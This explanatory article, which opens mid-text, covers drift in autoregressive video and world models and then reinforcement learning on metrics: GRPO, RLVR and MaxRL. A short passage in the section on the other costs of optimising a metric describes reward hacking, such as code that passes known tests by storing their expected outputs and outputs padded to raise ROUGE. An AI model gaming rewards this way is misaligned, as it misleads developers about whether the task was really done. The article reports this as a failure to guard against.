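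Most later work instead scores the model's own output. Minimum risk training does this for translations, and Marc'Aurelio Ranzato and colleagues proposed reinforcement learning against exposure bias in the same year as scheduled sampling. More recent methods use reinforcement learning to teach models to correct themselves. These methods never train the model to predict a recorded token after a history it does not fit. Their success is only indirect evidence about exposure bias because, as Arora and colleagues note, papers proposing such remedies report better results on tasks without showing that less exposure bias caused them. Developers of video generators have also tried to reduce the mismatch between training and generation, but *Macro-from-Micro Planning for High-Quality and Parallelized Autoregressive Long Video Generation* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that two such methods,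 Diffusion Forcing and Self Forcing, still accumulate significant errors in videos longer than about 30 seconds.

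## How video and world models drift over long rollouts

A video generator that produces a few seconds at a time can continue indefinitely by taking its own latest frames as input. Errors in earlier frames carry over into later ones, and after ten or thirty seconds the picture may have deteriorated badly, a failure known as drift. Developers have tried to prevent drift by changing the loss, the preceding frames that the model sees in training, or both. These choices depend on each other because the usual loss requires a recorded next frame, and no such recording exists when the model generated the preceding frames itself.

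### What drift looks like and how researchers measure it

Colours typically shift and textures lose detail. In *Rolling Forcing*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) also saw artefacts and unnatural motion in two-minute videos from several open models. Other videos freeze or repeat themselves, as those from the model of Wu and colleagues did. Forgetting is a separate problem. In *The Past Frames the Future*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out that practical generators receive only a limited number of recent frames. If someone opens a door and the camera then turns away for long enough, the model's input no longer shows that the door is open. The model may later show it closed, however well it has learnt to predict from the frames it receives.

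PSNR and LPIPS are of little use here, because a good ten-second continuation can differ completely from the recorded one. Researchers instead score parts of a video separately. *End-to-End Training for Autoregressive Video Diffusion via Self-Resampling* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) divides 15-second videos into thirds and scores each with VBench, a set of automatic quality measures. The NOVA model's visual score fell from 44.4 in the first third to 30.2 in the last. Liu and colleagues measure drift as the absolute difference in VBench's imaging quality between the first and last five seconds of a 30-second video, so a video that looks equally bad throughout has no drift.

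Another method compares each frame's features with those of the first frame and the one before. Chen, Wonka and colleagues (2026), in *PhysStream*, did this for a model that animates objects on a table while a user pushes them. The model trained on clips of 49 frames, about three seconds, and the test ran for 301 frames:

| Frames | Average consistency | Pushes with a response | Accuracy of direction |
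|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 95.5 | 100% | 95.2% |
| 101–200 | 92.3 | 92.5% | 87.1% |
| 201–300 | 87.2 | 87.7% | 73.7% |

They conclude that drift degraded the appearance of the video but not the model's ability to respond, although the last column suggests that it degraded both. A direction score of 100% means that an object moved exactly as commanded, and 50% means that it moved at a right angle to the command. A score of 73.7% would result if every object moved 62 degrees off course, compared with 25 degrees for the first hundred frames. However, the test had only five scenes.

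Consistency scores also have a serious weakness because a video in which nothing moves is perfectly consistent, as the *PhysStream* paper acknowledges. In its tests with a single moving object, a rival called PhysCtrl scored higher than PhysStream on all three consistency measures, although PhysCtrl's objects strayed an average of 105 pixels from their true paths, compared with 49 for PhysStream.

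### Teacher forcing on clean frames

Most current video generators are diffusion models. Many of them generate all frames of a clip together, but the models that continue a video from their own output produce one frame, or a short chunk of frames, at a time. Under teacher forcing, the history consists of clean recorded frames. To train on frame *i*, the algorithm mixes the recorded frame with Gaussian noise ε at a level *t* between 0 and 1, and the network *v* predicts the difference between noise and frame:

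$$x^i_t=(1-t)\,x^i+t\,\varepsilon,\qquad \text{loss}=\big\lVert(\varepsilon-x^i)-v_\theta(x^i_t,\,x^{<i},\,t)\big\rVert^2$$

This is squared error, but it need not blur the result, because the model generates each frame in many small steps.

Drift starts when generated frames replace recorded ones as the model's input. Suppose each frame comes out 1% darker than the one before. Recordings rarely darken for no reason, so the model has learnt to keep the brightness of the preceding frames, and each darker frame becomes the baseline for the next. After 100 frames, the brightness has fallen to 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, of its original level, although nobody would notice the error in a single frame.

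Teacher forcing also rewards copying. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Next Forcing* that neighbouring chunks look so alike that a model can remove much of its loss by reproducing the previous chunk with small corrections, without learning how the scene moves. At 50 frames per second, this shortcut leaves almost no loss. Copying might also help explain why some videos freeze.

### Why the usual loss needs a recorded history

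Recorded frames can be the wrong targets when a model is trained on its own rollouts, which is the obvious remedy for drift. If a recording shows a ball rolling left but the model's opening frames show it rolling right, training on the recorded next frame would teach the model that balls jump across the picture. Huszár found the same fault in scheduled sampling. The right target would be the next frame of the model's version of the video, which no recording contains.

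The two directions of KL divergence lead to the same conclusion. Split a video into an opening *a* and a continuation *b*. For real videos *p* and a model *q*, the chain rule gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(p,q)=\mathrm{KL}\big(p(a),q(a)\big)+\mathbb{E}_{a\sim p}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(b\mid a),\,q(b\mid a)\big)$$

$$\mathrm{KL}(q,p)=\mathrm{KL}\big(q(a),p(a)\big)+\mathbb{E}_{a\sim q}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(b\mid a),\,p(b\mid a)\big)$$

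Forward KL averages over real openings, each of which has a recorded continuation, so likelihood training leads to teacher forcing. Reverse KL averages over the model's own openings, which are the ones it will meet in use, but it requires the distribution of real continuations after them. *Context Forcing* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) starts from reverse KL, notes that this distribution is not accessible, and uses another model's continuations instead. The alternative is to alter the recorded history only slightly, so that the recorded next frame still fits.

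### Diffusion Forcing

*Diffusion Forcing* (Chen, Marti Monso et al., 2024) gives every frame its own random noise level during training, so the model sees histories of recorded frames that range from clean to unrecognisable. The loss is still the denoising loss, and the target is valid because the noisy frames come from the same recording. The model receives each frame's noise level, so it can learn how much to rely on that frame. During generation, a developer can add a little noise to earlier frames so that the model does not rely on their faulty details. The method was able to continue videos past the training length, while the baselines diverged.

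Liu and colleagues object that noise in the history also removes the clean reference needed to keep a scene consistent. Noise is also a poor imitation of a model's errors. If each pixel has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the average over 1,000 pixels is typically off by only about 0.003. A model can therefore estimate the overall brightness of a noisy frame almost perfectly, and if earlier errors have shifted that brightness by 0.02, the model can carry the shift into later frames.

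### Self Forcing

In Self Forcing, which Xun Huang and colleagues introduced in 2025, the model generates a whole clip during training, with each chunk conditioned on its own earlier chunks. A distribution-matching loss then compares generated clips as a group with real ones. It approximates reverse KL and, like the losses for one-step image generators, relies on the difference between two log-density gradients *s*:

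$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}\approx-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\big(s_{\text{data}}(x_t)-s_{\text{gen}}(x_t)\big)\,\frac{\partial x}{\partial\theta}\right]$$

where *x* is the generated clip and *x<sub>t</sub>* the same clip with added noise. A pretrained diffusion model, the teacher, supplies *s*<sub>data</sub>. A second network, which trains on the generator's output, supplies *s*<sub>gen</sub>. Their difference moves the clip towards videos that are more probable under the teacher than under the generator. No recorded next frame is necessary, so the history can be the one that the model will meet in use. The price is that the student can only be as good a guide to real video as its teacher, and that reverse KL penalises missing kinds of video only lightly.

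Training conditions match those in use only for the first five seconds, the length of a training clip. Liu and colleagues report severe error accumulation beyond that length. In tests by Guo and colleagues, Self Forcing had a visual score of 67.1 in the first five seconds, 66.2 in the next five and 63.0 in the last. Its temporal score fell from 90.0 to 84.3 as soon as the video exceeded the training length. Beyond that point, the histories are longer, and probably more damaged, than any in training.

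*Trajectory Forcing* (2026) cites reports that colour shift and blurring still occur after training on the model's own rollouts has removed the mismatch between training and generation, so exposure bias is not the only cause of drift.

Longer training rollouts help, but they expose a limit of the teacher. A successor called LongLive generates long videos in training and has a teacher score five-second pieces of them. The teacher isn't given the start of the video, so it cannot correct a face that has slowly changed. In *Context Forcing*, Chen, Wei and colleagues describe a dilemma: a model forgets if it is given little of the past, but drifts if it is given more of its own errors. Enlarging LongLive's memory from 3 to 5.25 seconds during generation made it drift. Their method uses a teacher that also receives the long history, and they add errors to that history in the teacher's training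 so that it learns to continue damaged videos sensibly. Their student can use more than 20 seconds of context.

Guo and colleagues also found that in a LongLive video of milk pouring into a glass, the level rose and then fell while the milk kept flowing. They attribute this to the teacher, which generates all frames of a clip together, so later frames can influence earlier ones. But this is a single example, and scoring short pieces separately, which they also mention, could explain it equally well.

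### Rolling Forcing

Self Forcing finishes each chunk before it starts the next, so it can't go back and correct an error. Rolling Forcing works on five chunks together, with noise that increases from the first, which is almost finished, to the last, which is pure noise. Each pass through the network removes some noise from all five, then the model outputs the first and adds a new one at the end. Chunks inside this window can influence each other in both directions, so a later chunk can help correct an earlier one. The model also keeps the opening frames in its context throughout, as a reference for colour and exposure.

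The model again trains on its own generated history, with a distribution-matching loss. Liu and colleagues use the window for half of the training updates and ordinary Self Forcing for the rest, because training with the window alone produced unnatural camera movement. Although they trained on five-second clips, imaging quality differed by 0.01 points between the beginning and end of 30-second videos, compared with 1.66 for Self Forcing.

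They call the window crucial, but their own tests suggest that the anchor matters more. The difference was 4.63 without the anchor, and 0.89 with the anchor but no window in either training or generation. Switching off the window only during generation raised the difference to 5.53, so a model trained with the window depends on the window. An anchor on the opening frames suits a video that stays in one place, but it does not help the model retain something that appeared halfway through, because the model drops frames that are neither recent nor part of the opening. The window also makes the video less interactive, since several chunks are already under way when the user gives a command.

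### Resampling Forcing

Guo and colleagues keep the recorded frame as the target but damage the history with the model's own errors. They add noise to a recorded frame up to a level *t<sub>s</sub>* and use the current model to remove it. The result resembles the recording but has the colours and textures that the model tends to produce. They condition each frame on the damaged ones before it, so errors also build up over time. The model then learns to predict the clean recorded frame from the damaged history, using the ordinary denoising loss. In the darkening video, it would learn to restore the brightness instead of continuing the decline.

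Choosing the level *t<sub>s</sub>* involves a trade-off. At zero, the method is the same as teacher forcing, and errors accumulate. Near one, the history retains so little of the recording that the recorded target no longer fits it, and the model learns to ignore the history. Guo and colleagues draw *t<sub>s</sub>* at random with a median of 0.375, where the mixture is five parts image to three parts noise. The method doesn't need a teacher model, but it still assumes that the model's errors leave the content of the scene recognisable.

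A comparison of ways to damage the history supports the idea. Over 15 seconds, the average visual score was 61.9 with plain noise, 62.5 when the model damaged each frame separately, and 64.3 when errors could build up from frame to frame. The scores for agreement with the text prompt were 21.4, 24.5 and 25.3, in the same order.

### How the schemes compare

The table combines the two sets of tests. Guo and colleagues report the visual scores and Liu and colleagues the last column.

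| Model | Visual score, 0–5 s | 5–10 s | 10–15 s | Difference in imaging quality over 30 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SkyReels-V2 (Diffusion Forcing) | 60.3 | 59.7 | 58.5 | 5.59 |
| Self Forcing | 67.1 | 66.2 | 63.0 | 1.66 |
| LongLive | 66.6 | 67.1 | 67.2 | |
| Resampling Forcing | 64.7 | 64.0 | 64.0 | |
| Rolling Forcing | | | | 0.01 |

It is unclear which of the first two models drifts more. Self Forcing lost 4.1 points of visual score in 15 seconds and SkyReels-V2 lost 1.7, but in a 30-second test with different prompts and a different measure, SkyReels-V2 had the larger difference in imaging quality. Self Forcing's lowest visual score was still higher than SkyReels-V2's highest, so a viewer may well prefer Self Forcing even though its score fell more.

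The figure of 0.01 for Rolling Forcing also needs some caution. It is probably a difference between averages over 200 videos, in which gains and losses cancel, because real changes of scene should move an individual video's score by more than that. The result for Resampling Forcing has a different limitation. The model had trained on 15-second videos, so the test did not exceed its training length, whereas it did exceed Self Forcing's.

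Chen, Wonka and colleagues made a more direct comparison for *PhysStream*. They trained the same starting model in three ways with equal computation and tested the best version of each on 64 clips. FVD is the video counterpart of FID, and FVMD is a similar distance computed from motion.

| Measure | Teacher forcing | Diffusion Forcing | Self Forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| FVD (lower is better) | 413.7 | 397.9 | 387.0 |
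| FVMD (lower) | 787.0 | 799.7 | 937.3 |
| Mean path error in pixels (lower) | 40.24 | 41.05 | 40.19 |
| Median path error in pixels (lower) | 32.00 | 31.76 | 31.32 |
| Tracked points lost or far off (lower) | 43.2% | 46.0% | 46.6% |
| Scene consistency (higher) | 96.6 | 96.1 | 95.9 |
| Object consistency (higher) | 85.3 | 83.8 | 85.2 |
| Optical-flow consistency (higher) | 81.7 | 80.8 | 75.4 |

Teacher forcing was best on five of the eight measures, though several differences are tiny. The comparison with Self Forcing is uneven because the other two models also received maps of where each object was. Self Forcing received only the pushes, since computing the maps during every training rollout was impractical. A teacher-forced model given only the pushes had an average FVMD of 941, close to Self Forcing's 937, so teacher forcing's lead in motion may come from the maps.

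More importantly, the test clips had 49 frames (three seconds), the same length as the training clips, which left little time for drift. The result shows that exposure bias does not always determine quality in short videos, and that the remedies can have drawbacks there. It does not show which scheme would work best over 300 frames, where the teacher-forced model itself deteriorated.

### World models used for planning

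A world model predicts what will happen after an action, so a robot can use one to try out plans before it moves. Planning requires more than a video that stays sharp for minutes. Developers train the model to predict the next state but use it to choose actions, and accurate predictions do not guarantee good actions. *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Lambert et al., 2020) analysed this mismatch and showed in experiments that it harmed one of the best algorithms of the time. A later survey, *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei et al., 2023), reports that a model's predictive accuracy often does not correlate with the quality of the actions chosen with it.

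Suppose 1% of a robot's recorded steps take place at the edge of a drop, and stepping over it always leads to a fall. One model has a loss of 0.01 nats on ordinary steps but gives the fall a probability of only 1%. Another has a loss of 0.10 on ordinary steps and predicts the fall with certainty. Their average losses are

$$0.99\times0.01+0.01\times4.61=0.056\qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.99\times0.10+0.01\times0=0.099$$

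Selecting models by likelihood favours the one that sends the robot over the edge. A perfect model would avoid this problem, so the mismatch comes from combining the likelihood objective with a model that cannot fit everything.

Planning also selects for a model's mistakes. Suppose only one of 1,000 candidate plans works, and the model approves that plan but also wrongly approves 1% of the others. It is right about 99% of the plans, but it approves about eleven, so a robot that picks one of these at random fails about ten times out of eleven. *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists this effect, known as model exploitation, among the lessons that developers of recent video world models have neglected.

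They also distinguish predicting what usually happens from predicting what an action would cause. If every recorded driver braked at red lights, a model could learn to predict stopping from the red light alone, without using the brake pedal input. Its predictions would be correct for every recorded drive. But if a planner used the model to simulate accelerating at a red light, the model would show the car stopping. More recordings of the same drivers would not correct this, because they would still include no examples of a car accelerating at a red light.

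How much drift matters depends on how the robot uses the model. Xu and colleagues note that in closed-loop control, real observations replace the generated frames after each action, so the history is real, as in teacher forcing, and drift doesn't build up. Their *Next Forcing* keeps this real history and also has the model predict the next three chunks, which makes copying less useful. After 20,000 training steps, success on a set of simulated robot tasks rose from 75.6% to 85.8%. A planner that imagines many steps ahead without new observations still depends on the model's own rollouts, and Yu and colleagues observe that many world models perform well when given recorded histories but much worse when given histories they generated themselves.

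Yu and colleagues therefore want developers to test whether control programs rank in the same order in the model as in the real environment, whether planning with the model improves real results, and how far an optimiser can exploit the model's errors. Their position paper relies largely on earlier work in reinforcement learning. They accept that visual quality can accompany usefulness in some settings, and that it is a proper target for a model meant only to produce video.

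## Training on the metric itself

If users judge a model by accuracy or a perceptual score such as LPIPS, the obvious remedy for poor output is to train on that score. Gradient descent cannot use most such scores directly, so reinforcement learning adjusts the probabilities of outputs instead. The model generates several outputs, a program scores them, and training makes the better ones more probable.

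### Turning scores into gradients

Let *R*(*y*) be the score, or reward, of an output *y*. The expected reward is the sum of *q*(*y*)*R*(*y*) over all outputs. Only *q* depends on the parameters, so nobody has to differentiate *R*. The gradient of *q* equals *q* times the gradient of log *q*, and so

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q_\theta}[R(y)]=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q_\theta}\big[(R(y)-b)\,\nabla_\theta\log q_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

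This is the policy gradient. The baseline *b*, often an average reward, leaves the expected gradient unchanged but makes estimates from a few samples less noisy. Apart from the factor *R* − *b*, each term is the gradient that maximum-likelihood training would use if *y* were a training example. The method therefore trains the model on its own outputs, raising the probability of those that score above the baseline and lowering the probability of those that score below it.

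GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which Zhihong Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024, takes its baseline from a group of *G* outputs for the same question. The weight of output *i*, called its advantage, is

$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\mathrm{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

Suppose a model answers a question four times and only one answer is right, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. Their mean is 0.25 and their standard deviation is 0.43, so the right answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If three answers are right, each gets 0.58 and the wrong one gets −1.73. If all four are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. Every token of an answer gets the same advantage, even if a single digit made the answer wrong.

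GRPO also limits how far one group of samples can move the model, and it subtracts a penalty β KL(*q*, *q*<sub>ref</sub>) for moving away from the starting model *q*<sub>ref</sub>. If the penalty applies to whole outputs and the reward is not rescaled, the best distribution is

$$q^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;q_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}$$

Maximizing a pass-or-fail reward with a KL penalty of weight β for departing from the original model multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e<sup>1/β</sup> and leaves the relative probabilities of the correct answers unchanged. Without the penalty, a model that can produce fifty correct solutions scores no higher than one that always repeats the same correct solution.

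### From translation scores to verifiable rewards

Franz Och trained statistical translation systems on their evaluation metrics in 2003, long before the current reasoning models. *Minimum Risk Training for Neural Machine Translation* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2015) extended the idea to neural networks by minimising the expected loss of the model's own translations, where the loss could be the negative of any score. In the paper's example, three candidate translations have losses of −1.0, −0.3 and −0.5. A model that gives them probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 has an expected loss of −0.50, and one that gives them 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2 has −0.83. The minimum is −1.0, which requires giving the best candidate all the probability. The expected score therefore keeps improving until the model produces only that candidate, whereas likelihood training would stop once the model matched the distribution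 of human translations.

Nobody can sum over all possible translations, so Shen and colleagues sampled up to 100 per sentence, added the human reference, and computed the expected loss over this set. Starting from a likelihood-trained model, they raised BLEU on Chinese-to-English validation sentences from 30.5 to 36.7. Two people compared 100 pairs of translations without knowing which model produced each one. They preferred the new model's version in about 54% of cases and the old one's in about 23%, so the improvement was not confined to BLEU. For translation into French and German, BLEU rose much less, by about 1.5 points.

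Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015) used the policy gradient for the same purpose in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*. They trained by likelihood first, then applied reinforcement learning to the last two or three words of each sentence and gradually extended it to the whole sentence. With greedy decoding, BLEU for German-to-English translation rose from 17.7 to 20.7. For headlines, ROUGE-2, the share of the reference's word pairs that the output contains, rose from 13.0 to 16.2.

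Developers of chatbots later used reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a neural network trained on people's preferences provides the reward. This network makes mistakes that a model can learn to exploit. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the network with a fixed rule, such as checking an answer against a known one or running tests on code. DeepSeek-R1 is a prominent example of a reasoning model trained this way.

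### RLVR for world models

Wu and colleagues applied RLVR to world models, using the accuracy of the predicted next state as the reward. One task was to predict what an action changes in a text game, such as whether a dish is now clean. They started from a 1.5-billion-parameter model, fine-tuned it by likelihood on correct answers from DeepSeek-R1, and then used GRPO with a reward of 1 for a completely correct prediction and 0 for anything else. The table gives accuracy on 2,954 test cases:

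| Model | Nothing changes | Something changes | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 12.0% | 0.1% | 7.1% |
| After likelihood fine-tuning | 38.9% | 24.2% | 32.9% |
| After RLVR, pass-or-fail reward | 73.6% | 33.1% | 57.0% |
| After RLVR, reward with partial credit | 83.7% | 33.8% | 63.2% |
| GPT-4 | 73.9% | 51.6% | 64.8% |

About 85% of the overall gain from the pass-or-fail reward came from cases in which nothing changes. Reinforcement learning used both these cases and cases in which something changes, but the 4,237 examples for likelihood fine-tuning all came from the second kind. Likelihood training on the same mixture might therefore have achieved part of the gain. The rise from 24.2% to 33.1% on cases with a change is better evidence that switching the objective helped.

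Wu and colleagues trained a model to predict changes to web pages, using the F1 score as the reward. This score combines the share of predicted changes that are correct with the share of real changes that the model predicted. It rose from 49.9% to 65.1% on a test set of only about 70 samples. A web agent that used the model to compare possible actions completed 14.3% of its tasks, up from 12.1%.

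The video model has 138 million parameters and predicts a robot's next seven camera frames from one frame and a list of planned actions. It represents each frame as 80 discrete tokens. The reward is the negative sum of absolute pixel error and LPIPS, both computed on the decoded frames. In the table, squared error and LPIPS are multiplied by 100:

| Model | Repetition rate | Squared error | PSNR | LPIPS |
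|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood training | 48.6% | 0.659 | 23.1 | 14.8 |
| Same model, repetitive predictions redrawn | 0% | 0.593 | 23.3 | 14.4 |
| After RLVR | 9.9% | 0.486 | 24.1 | 13.4 |

Wu and colleagues suggest that the original model repeats itself because about 20% of the tokens in each frame are the same as in the previous frame, which makes copying a useful shortcut. Greedy decoding cannot be the cause, because they sampled at a temperature of 1 from the 100 most probable tokens.

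The middle row shows a control that rejects repetitive predictions and draws again, without further training. Rejection lowered LPIPS by 0.4, compared with 1.4 for RLVR, so less repetition accounts for under a third of RLVR's gain.

Another 150,000 steps of likelihood training only brought LPIPS down to 14.5, whereas RLVR made its improvement in a few hundred steps. The steps are not comparable in compute, however, because a likelihood step used 32 recorded clips, while RLVR generated 16 predictions for each input in batches of 128. Still, the result suggests that too little training was not the only reason for the original model's poor score.

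### Scores against a single recorded future

A model can improve such scores without learning anything new about how the robot moves. Even a perfect model would halve its expected squared error if it always predicted the average outcome instead of sampling one, so the 26% reduction in the table could come partly from less varied predictions.

A perceptual score rewards blur less, but Blau and Michaeli's tradeoff still applies, and a model can still improve its score by varying its outputs less. Suppose an object appears on the left 60% of the time and on the right 40%. A model that draws the side from these probabilities is wrong 48% of the time, while one that always chooses the left is wrong 40% of the time. Any reward for matching the recorded side therefore favours the second model, even though it never places the object on the right.

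A test on a different task suggests that the video model did improve. Wu and colleagues let four robot-control programs open and close drawers inside the video model, and a person who did not know which model had produced a video judged whether the attempt succeeded. Across the eight combinations of program and task, the simulated success rates differed from the real ones by an average of 19 percentage points before RLVR and 11 points after it. The better of two hand-built simulators differed by 17 points. The video model was better suited to drawers than to tasks that involved picking up objects, where it often showed a successful grasp while the arm was still some distance from the object, probably because its training data contained no failed grasps.

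### Why the original model wins with a hundred samples

Wu and colleagues also compared the models on the best of several predictions, judged against the true next frame. A single prediction from the tuned model was better than the best of five from the original, but with 100 predictions each, the original was better. They tested this on single frames, not on the seven-frame task. They don't explain the result, but a loss of variety in the tuned model's predictions would be enough to cause it.

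The next table illustrates this with measured averages and invented spreads. Average LPIPS on single frames was 13.0 for the original model and 12.2 for the tuned one. Suppose the scores of repeated predictions follow a normal distribution, with a standard deviation of 0.6 for the original and 0.25 for the tuned model:

| Predictions drawn | Best score, original | Best score, tuned |
|---|---|---|
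| 1 | 13.0 | 12.2 |
| 5 | 12.3 | 11.9 |
| 100 | 11.5 | 11.6 |

The average score is the expected score of a single sample. The best score among several samples also depends on the spread, which matters more as the number of samples grows. Training on expected reward raises the average but does nothing to preserve the spread. A user without the true frame cannot pick the best of 100 samples, so the tuned model is usually more useful.

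Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found the same reversal in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. Models trained with RLVR solved more problems than their base models when given few attempts, but the base models had higher pass@N when N was large. The base models could already produce the solutions that the RLVR models wrote. Yue and colleagues concluded that the base model limits what RLVR can achieve, but that training on a stronger model's solutions could add new patterns of reasoning.

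A high pass@N at large N partly reflects luck, though. Answers in the AIME contest are whole numbers from 0 to 999. If a faulty solution ends in the right number one time in a thousand, 1,000 faulty attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one right answer. Raising the success rate from one in 10,000 attempts to one in two is also a large practical gain, even if the model could already produce the solution.

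Other researchers dispute that the limit is general. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) claims in its title that reinforcement learning with a curriculum, a planned progression of training problems, can take a model beyond the abilities of its base model. This is plausible because practice on easier problems could raise the model's success rate on harder ones from almost zero to a level high enough to learn from. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026), discussed below, instead attributes much of the lost variety to the choice of objective.

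### Other costs of optimising a metric

Training on one metric can make others worse. When Ranzato and colleagues rewarded ROUGE-2 on the headline task, BLEU was 5.8, compared with 8.2 after likelihood training. Rewarding BLEU raised it to 9.3 and gave a ROUGE-2 score of 15.1, compared with 16.2 from rewarding ROUGE-2 itself. Wu and colleagues trained five versions of their single-frame model, each on a different image metric, and each version generally did best on its own metric.

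Shen and colleagues found an exception. TER measures the edits needed to turn a translation into the reference, so lower is better, while NIST is another overlap score for which higher is better:

| Training objective | BLEU | TER | NIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 30.5 | 60.9 | 8.3 |
| BLEU | 36.7 | 53.5 | 8.9 |
| TER | 30.1 | 53.8 | 6.0 |
| NIST | 32.3 | 56.9 | 8.9 |

Training on BLEU improved BLEU, NIST and TER, whereas training on TER made NIST much worse. Training on BLEU even gave a slightly better TER than training on TER did, possibly because the models were trained on scores for single sentences but evaluated on scores for the whole test set. A metric that measures several aspects of quality may also be a safer target than one that measures only one.

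A model can also earn a high reward in ways its developers did not intend. For example, a program can pass known tests by storing their expected outputs instead of solving the problem. ROUGE-2 measures how much of the reference an output contains, so without a separate limit on length, extra words can raise the score but never lower it. Learned metrics have less obvious weaknesses. *BLEURT Has Universal Translations* (2023) used minimum risk training to analyse automatic translation metrics. Its title refers to a defect in one of them, the neural network BLEURT, which gives certain "universal" translations a high score whatever the source text is.

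Wu and colleagues had to prevent a simple version of this problem. The reward rule was correct, but nothing changes in over 85% of the recorded game transitions, so a model that always predicts "no change" would usually receive the full reward. They removed most of these transitions from training. Keeping more of them improved accuracy when nothing changed but reduced it when something did.

Reinforcement learning can also worsen calibration, as in GPT-4, because expected reward does not require the model's probabilities to match frequencies in the data.

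### Why likelihood training has to come first

The policy gradient can only use outputs that the model generates. In the text game, the starting model was right 0.08% of the time when something changed. If every question were equally hard, only 0.4% of five-answer groups would contain a correct answer, and the model would learn nothing from the rest under a pass-or-fail reward. After likelihood fine-tuning, accuracy was 24.2%, and on the same assumption 75% of groups would contain a correct answer. The fine-tuning data cost less than $40 to generate.

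Ranzato and colleagues never got the policy gradient to converge from a random start. A random model has to choose among about 10,000 words at every position, whereas a likelihood-trained model in their tests had a perplexity of 50. Over a ten-word headline, the effective number of possibilities is 10<sup>40</sup> for the random model and about 10<sup>17</sup> for the trained one. BLEU and ROUGE also give partial credit, so the model can get a useful signal without producing an exact match.

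Likelihood training doesn't require the model to produce good outputs itself, because the training examples supply them. It can therefore raise the probability of an output the model would never have found on its own. RLVR usually cannot, but it can shift probability toward the correct outputs among those the model already produces. The entropy penalty of Dhanakshirur and colleagues also concentrates probability on fewer outputs, but regardless of whether they are correct.

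### Maximising the likelihood of success

*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that RLVR optimises the wrong function of *p*, the total probability that a model gives to acceptable answers to a question. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the average of *p*, and the paper proposes maximising the average of log *p* instead. Log *p* is the log-likelihood of giving an acceptable answer, so maximising it does not require the model to imitate the wording of a recorded solution.

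The logarithm gives more weight to hard questions. Raising *p* from 0.01 to 0.02 adds 0.69 to log *p*, while raising it from 0.50 to 0.51 adds 0.02. The average of *p* increases equally in both cases. A series expansion relates the two objectives:

$$\log p=-\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac{(1-p)^k}{k},\qquad \nabla\log p=\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac1k\,\nabla\,\text{pass@}k$$

The quantity (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup> is the chance that *k* attempts all fail. The first term, −(1 − *p*), has the same gradient as *p*, so ordinary reinforcement learning, which maximises *p*, is a first-order approximation to maximising the likelihood of success. The approximation is close on easy questions but poor on hard ones. At *p* = 0.9, the first term is −0.100 and log *p* is −0.105. At *p* = 0.01, the first term is −0.99 and log *p* is −4.61.

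Nobody can compute log *p* exactly for a language model, but a small change to the policy gradient approximates its gradient. Suppose *K* of *N* sampled answers are correct. The usual estimate adds up the gradients of the correct answers and divides by *N*. Dividing by *K* instead gives an unbiased estimate of the first *N* terms of the series. More samples therefore bring the objective itself closer to log *p*, whereas in ordinary reinforcement learning they only reduce noise. In practice the method, called MaxRL, also subtracts a baseline and uses the advantage

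$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\mathrm{mean}(R)}{\mathrm{mean}(R)}$$

In the example with one right answer out of four, the right answer gets 3 and each wrong one −1. The objectives differ in how much they value a small increase in *p* at different levels of difficulty:

| Chance of success | Expected reward | GRPO | MaxRL, 16 terms | log *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 10.1 | 14.9 | 100 |
| 50% | 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
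| 99% | 1 | 10.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, it gives as much weight to progress on questions the model almost always answers correctly as to progress on questions it almost always gets wrong. The MaxRL paper conjectures that this weighting contributes to the drop in pass@*N* when the training set has many easy questions.

The first test of MaxRL was on image classification, where log *p* is ordinary cross-entropy and can be optimised exactly. With enough samples, MaxRL closely followed cross-entropy training, while the plain policy gradient barely improved on its low initial success rate. On a task with a million different mazes, MaxRL with 16 samples per maze did better than GRPO with 128.

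In a 50-epoch experiment on GSM8K with a 360-million-parameter model, GRPO reached its best pass@1 after about 10 epochs. MaxRL overtook it after about 30 and finished with a higher pass@1. MaxRL also raised pass@*N* above the base model's level for much of the training, while GRPO's pass@*N* fell sharply.

The largest tests used Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters and four mathematics benchmarks. MaxRL matched or exceeded GRPO on all four. In seven of the eight model-benchmark combinations, it also improved pass@*N* over both GRPO and the base model. With a perfect verifier to pick out correct answers, it needed 2.3 to 19.2 times fewer samples than GRPO to reach the same success rate. These results weaken the claim that reinforcement learning must reduce how many problems a model can solve given many attempts, though only for fairly small models.

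MaxRL requires a pass-or-fail reward, so it does not directly apply to scores like LPIPS. Because it gives more weight to hard questions, verifier errors could also do more damage. If one answer in sixteen passes, its advantage is 15 under MaxRL and 3.9 under GRPO, so MaxRL would reinforce a wrongly passed answer about four times as strongly as GRPO would.
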